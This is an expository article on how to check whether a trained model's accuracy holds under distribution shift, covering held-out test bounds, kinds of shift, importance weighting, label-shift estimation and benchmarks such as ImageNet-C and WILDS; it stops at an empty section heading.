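# Checking whether a trained model's behaviour holds on unlabelled inputs beyond its training distribution

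## The i.i.d. assumption and how it fails

A machine learning model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the animal attached, and then makes predictions on unlabelled inputs. Developers usually check a model by holding back some of the labelled data, running the model on it and counting how often the model is right. This works when later inputs resemble the held-back ones, but often they don't, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or people have started writing about a new topic. Distribution shift is any such difference between the test data and the data the model is used on. Researchers have developed methods for finding out whether a model still works after a shift, using few new labels or none.

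Camera traps give a fairly clean example. Ecologists leave these heat- or motion-triggered cameras in the wild and collect far more pictures than they can sort by hand, so they would like to train a classifier on a few pilot sites and use it everywhere else. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tried this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a standard image network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from the familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the gap remained. The animals were much the same across the small region, and the overall mix of classes was similar at the old and new sites,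 so a change in the mix probably does not explain the higher error at the new sites.

An ecologist who knew only the model's score on pictures from familiar cameras would expect about one mistake in five at a new site, but the model would make about two in five. The new pictures have no labels, so the ecologist couldn't measure the higher error rate directly.

### What a held-out score guarantees

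In this section, x is an input, y is its label and f is the model. The training set and the held-out test set both come from the source distribution, p_S(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair of input and label. The examples on which people will use the model come from the target distribution, p_T(x, y). The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that training, test and deployment examples are all drawn independently from one distribution, so p_S = p_T.

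Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), relies on the i.i.d. assumption. It chooses the model f that minimises the average loss on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. It uses this average to estimate the risk, which is the expected loss over the source distribution.

The held-out test then goes as follows. Fix the model, take n labelled examples that played no part in building it, and record 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Under the i.i.d. assumption these are n independent draws of a quantity whose mean is a, the model's true accuracy. Their average, â, is the test score. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far the two can lie apart:

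P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 10,000, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. So 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% probability. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples. The bound does not depend on the model's size or how it was trained, which is a large part of the appeal of held-out testing. Guaranteeing accuracy in advance, from the training data alone, can require trillions of examples where thousands are enough in practice, according to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

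The model must be fixed before it is scored on the test examples, and this condition is easy to break even when the data never change. If a team chooses 20 models beforehand and scores them on the same 10,000 examples, the margin that covers all 20 at once widens to about 1.8 points. Once the developers adjust a model in response to its test score, the simple bound no longer applies.

Moving to new cameras breaks a different step of the argument. The inequality still holds, but its a is accuracy on p_S, and the ecologist needs accuracy on p_T. The two are guaranteed to be equal only under the i.i.d. assumption. Extra held-out data make the estimate of source accuracy more precise, but they don't bound target accuracy. In the camera study, the familiar-camera test set had 15,827 images. The cameras shoot in bursts of up to five frames, so the images are not fully independent, but even with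 a generous allowance for the bursts, the bound is about 2.4 points. On the full test sets, which include empty frames, the error rose from 20.83% on familiar cameras to 41.08% on new ones.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the target risk as R_T(f) = R_S(f) + Δ(f), where Δ is the change in risk due to the change in distribution. Held-out testing estimates R_S, but any conclusion about Δ requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

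### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify these assumptions by which part of the distribution stays the same. Any joint distribution can be factored in two ways. The first, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y∣x), multiplies the distribution of inputs by the probability of each label given the input. The second, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x∣y), multiplies the distribution of labels by the distribution of inputs given each label. The formulas below follow a table in Michel (2021), *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*.

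| Kind of shift | Source → target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p_S(x) p(y∣x) → p_T(x) p(y∣x) | Photographs of cats and dogs in training, cartoons of them in use |
| Label shift | p_S(y) p(x∣y) → p_T(y) p(x∣y) | A disease becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | p(x) p_S(y∣x) → p(x) p_T(y∣x) | Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis |
| Subpopulation shift | Σ αₖ pₖ(x, y) → Σ βₖ pₖ(x, y) | The share of British English in a stream of text goes up |

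In the last row, each pₖ is the distribution within one group, and only the groups' weights change, from αₖ to βₖ. In the concept-shift row, the distribution of inputs stays fixed, though in practice it often changes as well.

A shift that leaves one part of the joint distribution unchanged can still change the others. Take a symptom that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have. If 10% of patients are ill, a patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of being ill. If the disease becomes rarer and only 1% of patients are ill, the chance falls to about 8%. This is label shift, because the symptoms within each group, p(x∣y), are the same as before, but p(y∣x) has changed substantially. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates these side effects: label shift changes p(x) and p(y∣x) along with p(y), while covariate shift changes p(x∣y) and may or may not change p(y).

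Which assumption suits a problem depends partly on whether the label produces the input or the input produces the label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends label shift in the first case, as when a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift in the second. Real cases can be harder to classify. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with natural shifts, reports that lighting, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation vary drastically between camera traps, as does the relative frequency of the animals. A coyote is labelled a coyote at every site, which points to covariate shift, but a dark and blurred frame might be more likely to show a coyote at one site than at another, in which case p(y∣x) has changed too. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the most common mistake in this area is to name a shift without checking whether the part that supposedly stays fixed is believable.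 That seems right, and it matters for every method that estimates accuracy without labels, since each one relies on some part staying fixed.

### Spurious correlations and calibration

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps prediction on the source distribution but fails on some target distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. It would also have scored almost perfectly on a held-out test set, because the healthy samples there would have come from students too.

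Suppose each input has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a shortcut feature that agrees with it in 95% of source examples and 30% of target examples. A model that relies on the shortcut scores 95% on held-out source data and 30% on the target. ERM can produce such a model if the core feature is harder to learn. The 5% of source examples where the two features disagree are the only evidence in the training data about which one to rely on. If the spurious correlation is complete, the shortcut agrees with the label in every source example, so the training data contain no evidence for choosing between the two features.

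Models also learn shortcuts from text. Michel notes that in datasets where a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, crowdworkers often wrote the contradictions by simply adding "not" or "never". Models trained by ERM learn to rely on these negation words and fail on examples where the words appear without a contradiction.

A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its accuracy could be estimated without labels by averaging its confidence. But calibration, like accuracy, depends on the distribution, and a model calibrated on one may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a model gives patients with the symptom described above a 50% chance of illness, and this is calibrated when 10% of all patients are ill. If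 only 1% are ill, the correct probability is about 8%, so the model's output is about 42 percentage points too high.

### Unusual inputs, changed distributions and wrong answers

People who monitor models ask at least three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an input is unusual, whether the distribution has changed, and whether the model's outputs are still correct.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify whether a single input comes from outside the source distribution. Many detectors rely on the model's uncertainty, or on how far the input lies from the training data in the model's internal features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither quantity measures whether an input is OOD. For example, a model can be unsure about an ordinary input that is ambiguous. Larger models and more data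 did not remove the problem. Even a perfect detector would not establish whether the model classifies an input correctly, since a classifier may well recognise a cartoon cat that is unlike anything in its training set.

Tests for a changed distribution compare a batch of new inputs with source inputs. They can be very sensitive to a change yet reveal little about errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, looks closely at four datasets, including hospital readmissions of diabetic patients and credit defaults. All five general-purpose shift detectors separated source from target with an AUROC of at least 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random target input a higher score than a random source input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet on all four datasets the drop in accuracy stayed under 4.84 points,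 the threshold for harm that the study derives from Hoeffding's inequality. A four-point drop could still matter a lot to a bank, but a detector's alarm alone would not have shown how large the drop was.

The input distribution and the model's accuracy can each change without the other. Let M be the set of input–label pairs that the model gets wrong. The model's source error is the probability of M under p_S, its target error is the probability of M under p_T, and its loss of accuracy is the target error minus the source error. Moving probability among the pairs outside M, which the model gets right, can set off every shift detector without changing accuracy. If all the labels flip and the inputs stay the same, a test on inputs finds nothing, but the model's right answers become wrong and its wrong answers become right.

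The question about accuracy therefore needs its own definition of harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss rises too far above its source risk, regardless of how much the inputs have changed. Measuring that rise directly requires labels, which in medicine may come late or never, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes. Someone deciding whether to keep using a model needs to know whether it is still accurate, and answers to the other two questions are at best indirect evidence of that.

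### Language model scores that go stale

Mixing the training and test data and splitting them again can make the i.i.d. assumption hold. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which Census workers had written the training digits and high-school students the official test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out Census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later mixed both groups into the training and test sets, with no writer in both sets, to create MNIST, which was the standard digit dataset for years. This made the test score meaningful again for a mixed population, but it did not help anyone who wanted to use a model trained on Census workers' digits to read students' digits.

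Thomas and colleagues argue that language model benchmarks do something similar with time, by averaging over questions from many years. In October 2026 they published measurements of how much web text changes over time. They split three large collections of web text used for training by year, the longest running from 2013 to 2025. Documents grew longer and more compressible. The mix of parts of speech and the mix of topics moved further from their 2013 levels almost every year. So did the average embedding, a vector that a separate model computes to represent a document's meaning. Within one collection, this drift grew about as large as the distance between two of the collections in 2013. Some of the change comes from the crawler rather than the web. The sharpest yearly changes in topic fall in 2017, when Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, widened its coverage.

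To test whether the drift affects models, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection and tested it on every other year. They subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year, so that years with harder text would not distort the comparison. The excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the years. It was larger when models were tested on text from after their training year, as happens when people use them, than on text from before it.

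The researchers then ran 19 open-weight model variants on 12 dated datasets, covering tasks such as patent classification and biomedical questions, and tried to predict each year's score from earlier ones. Predictions that used the average over all past years, in effect a pooled benchmark score, were off by 3.1 points on average (on a scale of 0 to 100). Reusing the latest year's score gave an average error of 2.0 points, and Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, gave 1.9. Drift can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse on data from later years in a citation-prediction task, but better in a task with questions about the news.

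Even an error of three points, small compared with the camera-trap example, can be enough to pick the wrong model. On a task of sorting arXiv papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. Scores from before Qwen overtook Llama dominated the average. Across all the datasets, the time-aware yearly forecasts roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

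More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better model choices. With monthly data, reusing the latest score cut the forecast error by 19.8% compared with the pooled average, but it picked the best model less often. Most of the improvement was common to all 19 variants, so it did not help rank them. Once the researchers removed the shared part, the reduction in error fell to 3.3%.

There is strong evidence that evaluations become outdated, and keeping the dates on test data takes almost no effort. But all of these forecasts need labels, because someone has to grade last year's answers before anyone can predict this year's score. They also work only if the drift is gradual, and they can't be used for a camera at a new site, which has no data from previous years.

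## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal about accuracy

A camera at a new site has no labelled pictures from earlier years, but it takes unlabelled ones from its first day. With enough of them, an ecologist can learn p_T(x) precisely. Accuracy also depends on p_T(y∣x), about which unlabelled pictures contain no direct evidence. Different assumptions about how p_T(y∣x) relates to the source distribution can give very different estimates of accuracy.

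### A two-cell example

Suppose a clinic's model predicts whether a patient is ill using only whether they have a cough. Patients without a cough are in cell A, and those with one are in cell B. In the source data, half the patients are ill (y = 1). Cell A contains 90% of the healthy patients and 30% of the ill ones. The model predicts "healthy" in A and "ill" in B, so its source error is 20%.

The model is then used at a second clinic, where 84% of patients are in cell A and nobody has a diagnosis yet. The table gives the make-up of the source and two possible versions of the target.

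| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, healthy (model right) | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| A, ill (model wrong) | 15% | 21% | 3% |
| B, healthy (model wrong) | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| B, ill (model right) | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| All patients in A | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Error | 20% | 23% | 12% |

Under covariate shift, the chance of illness within each cell stays the same. A quarter of the patients in A are still ill and an eighth of those in B are still healthy, so the error is 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5% = 23%. Under label shift, the proportion who cough stays the same among healthy patients and among ill patients. If q is the new share of healthy patients, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, which gives q = 0.9. The model misclassifies 10% of healthy patients and 30% of ill ones, so the error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

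The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model has become better or worse. Seeing more undiagnosed patients would make the 84% figure more precise, but wouldn't help to choose between the assumptions. If p(y∣x) can change freely (unrestricted concept shift), the error can be anything from 0%, if everyone in A is healthy and everyone in B is ill, to 100%, if it is the other way round.

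### The identifiability result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that the source distribution p_S(x, y) and the target input distribution p_T(x) are known exactly, and call a quantity identifiable if this knowledge leaves it only one possible value. They show that, for an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_S(x, y) and p_T(x), together with any assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible p_T(y∣x).

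p_T(x) and p_T(y∣x) together determine the error of every classifier, which proves one direction. For the other direction, if two versions of the target's p(y∣x), called p and p′, both fit what is known, we can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under p than under p′, and 1 wherever it is less likely. On every input where the two versions differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under p, so its error is higher under p than under p′ even though the observable data are identical. In the clinic example, illness is more likely under covariate shift than under label shift in both cells, so this classifier predicts that everyone is healthy. Its error is 35% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift.

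As a corollary, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method returns one estimate for the second clinic, and an estimate that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift. Garg and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, in an example with two bell curves, every classifier has different errors under the two assumptions. This seems to rest on a sign error in their derivation. If the labels are equally common in the source, a classifier that splits the line midway between the two curves has the same error under both assumptions. The corollary still holds, because one classifier whose errors differ is enough to prove it.

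The proposition is about arbitrary classifiers, so practical methods try to avoid its limit by focusing on a particular model. One model's error can be the same under many versions of p_T(y∣x), for example if extra mistakes in cell A balance fewer mistakes in cell B. An assumption about how the model behaves can therefore replace an assumption about the shift. The same paper proposes such a method, which counts how many target inputs pass a confidence threshold, and states that this method must also fail on some shifts. A bound based on disagreement between rival classifiers also needs its own assumption.

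A similar result holds for models that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, require the set to contain the true label at a chosen rate for every class separately. Returning every label meets this requirement but is useless. They construct two targets that share the same source data and unlabelled inputs but need different thresholds for including one class. A label-free rule that meets the requirement on both targets has to return needlessly large sets on one of them, however many unlabelled inputs it has.

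Weaker assumptions than pure covariate shift or pure label shift remain possible. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes *sparse joint shift*, which allows the labels and a few features to change together. Label shift and covariate shift in a few features are both special cases. The remaining features are needed to identify what changed, so this assumption would not help the clinic, which records only one feature.

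### Importance weighting under covariate shift

If p(y∣x) stays the same, the source labels are still informative, but the source has the wrong mix of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mix. It gives each source example the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) and averages the weighted losses:

R_T(f) = E_S[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]

In the clinic, the weights are 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 in A and 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 in B. The weighted error is 1.4 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 23%, as before. For images or text, the two densities are unknown, so practitioners often train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its probability of "target" divided by its probability of "source" estimates w(x).

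The formula requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. For inputs that are impossible in the source, the weight divides by zero and there are no source labels to reweight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the source's p(y∣x) has no definite value for these inputs, so it is meaningless to assume that it stays the same. If 10% of the second clinic's patients had a symptom that never occurred in the source, the model could be wrong about all or none of them, so its overall error would be uncertain by ten percentage points.

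If the source and target overlap only thinly, a few examples get very large weights and the accuracy estimate becomes imprecise. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that when the weights are known and never exceed M, the Hoeffding margin for the weighted estimate is M times the margin for an ordinary test score. With 10,000 source examples, the clinic's margin goes from 1.4 points to 1.9. If some group made up 0.1% of the source and 5% of the target, its weight would be 50 and the margin would be 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

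That bound is too pessimistic here, because most examples have weights near 1. A second bound in the same paper uses the average squared weight, E_S[w²], which equals one plus the variance of the weights. Under this bound, the true error exceeds the estimate by at most about 5.5 points, with 95% probability. That margin is still large for 10,000 labels, but only about ten of them come from the group that makes up a twentieth of the target.

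The variance can also be infinite. If the source and target are bell curves with the same centre, this happens when the target's variance is at least twice the source's. Cortes and colleagues describe a case where the target is ten times as wide as the source. The most extreme of m source examples then gets a weight of roughly m^0.99, although all m weights should add up to about m. In their experiment on training with importance weights, the classifier's error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples when the source curves were 0.3 times as wide as the target's. When they were 0.75 times as wide, the classifier learned fairly quickly.

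Thin overlap is more likely when inputs have many features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analysed this problem for medical and social research that compares treated people with untreated ones, and the same mathematics applies to source and target. If overlap is good everywhere, no classifier can separate the two groups very well. But many slightly informative features can together separate them almost perfectly, so overlap can stay good as features are added only if the average difference per feature shrinks towards zero or the features are strongly correlated.

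A classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs can help check whether importance weighting is likely to work. Suppose it is 99% accurate on an even mix of the two. The region it labels "target" must then contain at least 98% of the target inputs and at most 2% of the source inputs. Importance weighting would have to estimate accuracy on nearly all of the target from at most 2% of the labelled source data. It therefore works worst when the shift is very easy to detect.

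One response is to ignore features unrelated to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network to compress the p original features into d new ones, then estimate the weights from those. Their theoretical bound on the excess error shrinks at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)), where n is the number of examples and β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With β = 1, 20 original features and 2 compressed ones, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples instead of about 4 million times as many. On six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants.

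The improved rate requires the compressed features to keep everything in the input that helps predict the label. If the network discards something useful, the probability of the label given the compressed features may differ between source and target even when p(y∣x) is the same. Dropping features increases the overlap between source and target but makes the covariate-shift assumption less plausible.

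### Estimating new label proportions under label shift

Under label shift the weights depend on the label, with w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y), but p_T(y) is unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*) estimate it from the model's own predictions. They imagine a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes, but under label shift its error rate within each class hasn't changed.

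The method first uses labelled source data to fill in a confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of examples with prediction i and true label j. It then runs the model on the target inputs and records the share q_i of each prediction. The weights solve Cw = q. For the clinic, this means solving

0.45w₀ + 0.15w₁ = 0.84
0.05w₀ + 0.35w₁ = 0.16

The solution is w₀ = 1.8 and w₁ = 0.2, so 10% of the new patients are ill. Counting the patients the model predicts are ill would have given 16%. Applying the same weights to the source mistakes gives an error rate of 1.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 12%.

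Besides label shift, the method requires that every label in the target also occurs in the source and that C is invertible. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, so the method suits neural networks. However, a weak model makes the estimate noisier. In the clinic, the rates at which the two classes fall in cell A differ by 60 points, so a one-point error in the 84% becomes an error of about 1.7 points in the estimated share of ill patients. If the rates differed by only 10 points, the same error would become 10 points.

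The main alternative chooses the weights that make the target inputs most likely, using the probabilities the model assigns to each label. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that this treats the model's outputs as the true p_S(y∣x), so it depends on calibration, unlike the confusion matrix method. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes these two approaches as the state of the art for already trained models.

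Both return single numbers that can look more certain than they are. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) found that, with only 100 source and 100 target examples, prediction sets using estimated weights contained the right answer much less often than the intended 90% of the time. The paper's remedy is to put a confidence interval around every entry of C and q, then find all the weights consistent with those intervals. If each entry in the clinic's equations is known only to within one percentage point, the share of ill patients could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Across that range, the estimated error varies only from 11% to 13% if the error rates within each class are held fixed.

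Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If 95% of the new patients were in cell A, no mix of healthy and ill patients could explain it, because even an entirely healthy population would have only 90% there. The equations would then give a negative weight. Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general test, which reweights the source inputs with the estimated weights and checks whether they match the target inputs. A mismatch is evidence against label shift. A match doesn't confirm it, because when 84% of the clinic's new patients are in cell A, the match is exact and would be equally exact under covariate shift.

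The experiments in that paper created label shift by resampling image datasets class by class, so the assumption held by construction. Real data can break it in ways that are hard to notice. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a case where the target's annotation standard could not record one of the classes. The procedures it tested for estimating label proportions and detecting the mismatch did not reveal this, and the researchers had to learn it from the patient cohort's documentation.

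### Omitted variables in language models

Lipton and colleagues also note that neither covariate shift nor label shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) argues that this is usually the case with text. Some relevant variables are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, but the model loses them when it turns the text into a numerical representation, h(X).

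Their starting point is an estimator that combines importance weights α with a second model g, which predicts the loss on each input. It averages g over the target inputs, then adds a weighted correction for g's mistakes on the source:

L = E_T[g] + E_S[α(ℓ − g)]

Statisticians call this *doubly robust* because it gives the right answer if either α or g is correct. But if α and g use only h(X) as input, both can be wrong because they omit the same variable, and more data will not remove the resulting bias.

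The size of the bias is at most ρ·C_Y·C_D·σ·ν. The data determine σ, the typical size of g's mistakes on the source, and ν, whose square is the average squared weight, the same quantity that controls the variance of importance weighting. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much of g's remaining error they would explain, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated. Adding the product to the estimated loss gives a worst case.

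For the clinic, σν is about 0.44. If ρ·C_Y·C_D is 0.1, the covariate-shift estimate of 23% could be off by 4.4 points. A value of 0.25 would allow an error just large enough to bring the estimate down to the 12% that label shift implies. The unlabelled data cannot determine which value is right. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible value by measuring how much difference it makes to hide some known features, or to use a richer representation instead of a simple one.

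The bound was tested on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with competition problems from the MATH dataset as the source. The targets were two modified versions of those problems, one with different surface details, such as the numbers, and the other with different solution logic. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic on both, and more so when the logic had changed.

As the researchers raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case estimate eventually matched the true performance. This is limited evidence, because a bound that keeps getting more pessimistic will eventually reach any result worse than the original estimate. They also used target labels to find the strength at which the two matched, so the experiment doesn't show that a strength chosen in advance would have given an accurate estimate.

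Comparing representations is more informative. The team estimated α and g with word lists, with older language models such as BERT, and with GPT-4.1 itself. On the problems with changed logic, most of the weaker representations gave a ν² near 1, meaning that nearly all the weights were about 1. These representations therefore showed effectively no shift to correct, even though GPT-4.1 does worse on these problems. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger difference between the two sets of problems, and the estimate based on it needed the smallest allowance for omitted variables.

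The researchers also trained models to minimise the worst case instead of the ordinary estimate. On sentences rated for emotion, target performance was best with ρ·C_Y·C_D set to about 0.8. On a hate-speech task with Reddit comments as the source and comments from Gab, another social network, as the target, the best value was about 0.06. Above these values, training became too pessimistic and the gains shrank. The best values differed by a factor of more than ten, and the researchers needed target labels to find them.

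## How benchmarks outside the training distribution are built and scored

Most research on distribution shift, including the experiments of Lin and colleagues, depends on labelled target data. Researchers take a labelled dataset that differs from the training data, hide its labels and treat it as a stand-in for future unlabelled inputs. They then use the labels to score the model as in an ordinary held-out test.

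A benchmark can also test a method for estimating a model's accuracy. For example, the method might receive labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and estimate that the model is 71% accurate on the target. If researchers then use the withheld target labels to find that the true accuracy is 64%, the estimate is off by 7 points. Evaluating such a method takes many shifts, because each shifted dataset tests only one estimate of a given model's accuracy, even if it contains thousands of examples.

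### Corrupting existing images

Synthetic corruption is the easiest way to create a shift, because a blurred picture of a frog still shows a frog and needs no new label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption was applied at five levels of severity, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted versions of every image.

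Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption c by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c}(model) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

Here E_{s,c} is the error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error is the mean of the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 76.7%, meaning that its error averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's across the corruptions. Multiplying each ratio by AlexNet's published error gives ResNet-50 an average error of about 61% on corrupted images, compared with 23.9% on clean ones. The error ranged from about 32% for brightness changes to about 77% for impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture.

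ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet, but its error rises by about as much from clean to corrupted images. AlexNet's error rises by about 35 points, from 43.5% to 79%, and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate in general. The error on corrupted images matters when choosing between the two networks, while the rise matters more when judging how far to trust a held-out score.

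The benchmark's rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and it includes four others for tuning. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Robustness to synthetic corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts either. *WILDS* cites a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images.

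### Repeating the data collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new ImageNet test set without a distribution shift. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and crowdworkers to check the labels. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images, called ImageNet-V2, was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

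They split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The drop in accuracy from the old test set S to the new test set S′ has three parts: the effect of years of tuning models against S, the difference between the underlying distributions D and D′, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost more if tuning were the main cause. The ranking of the models also barely changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to the difference between the distributions.

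Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) traced much of this difference to how the team had selected the images. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agree that an image shows its class. This measurement was noisy because each image had only about ten workers. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to flipping every coin in two piles ten times, where one pile always lands heads and the other is fair. The fair coins that land heads all ten times have the same record as the coins in the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, the Flickr candidates were probably less clear on average than the ImageNet images, so a candidate's high score was often due to chance.

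Recht and colleagues had checked that the average selection frequencies of the two image sets matched, but they used the same noisy measurements for the check as for the selection. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for the ImageNet-V2 images. After correcting for the bias from the noisy measurements, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The models are less accurate on ImageNet-V2, but most of the drop seems to come from less recognisable pictures.

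### New hospitals, cameras and years

Natural shifts are closer to what a model's users will face. The table shows three of the ten datasets in *WILDS*. Macro F1 is calculated by scoring each species on both missed animals and false identifications, then averaging the scores so that every species has equal weight. All the models were trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM).

| Dataset | Size | Test data | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
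|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 tissue images from 5 hospitals | A new hospital | Accuracy in detecting tumours | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| FMoW | 523,846 satellite images | Later years | Land-use accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

A lower score on new data can also mean that the new data are harder for any model. For example, wheat heads are harder to pick out in densely planted fields, so a wheat detector may do worse in a region with dense fields even if it was trained there. To check for this with satellite images, *WILDS* replaced part of the training data with images from the later years, then tested on other images from those years. The model scored the 48.6% shown in the table, so the later images were not too hard to learn.

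For cameras and hospitals, the comparison uses held-out images from the training sites, so it does not control for differences in difficulty between sites. This probably matters little for the cameras, because there are hundreds and the team assigned them at random, but it could matter for the five hospitals. Results at the new hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, so a single run could be misleading.

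*WILDS* includes its datasets because models did much worse on them after the shift. It leaves out datasets without a large drop in performance, including ones for object recognition in driving across different places and for Yelp reviews by different users. *WILDS* is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can seriously reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

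### Leaving one domain out

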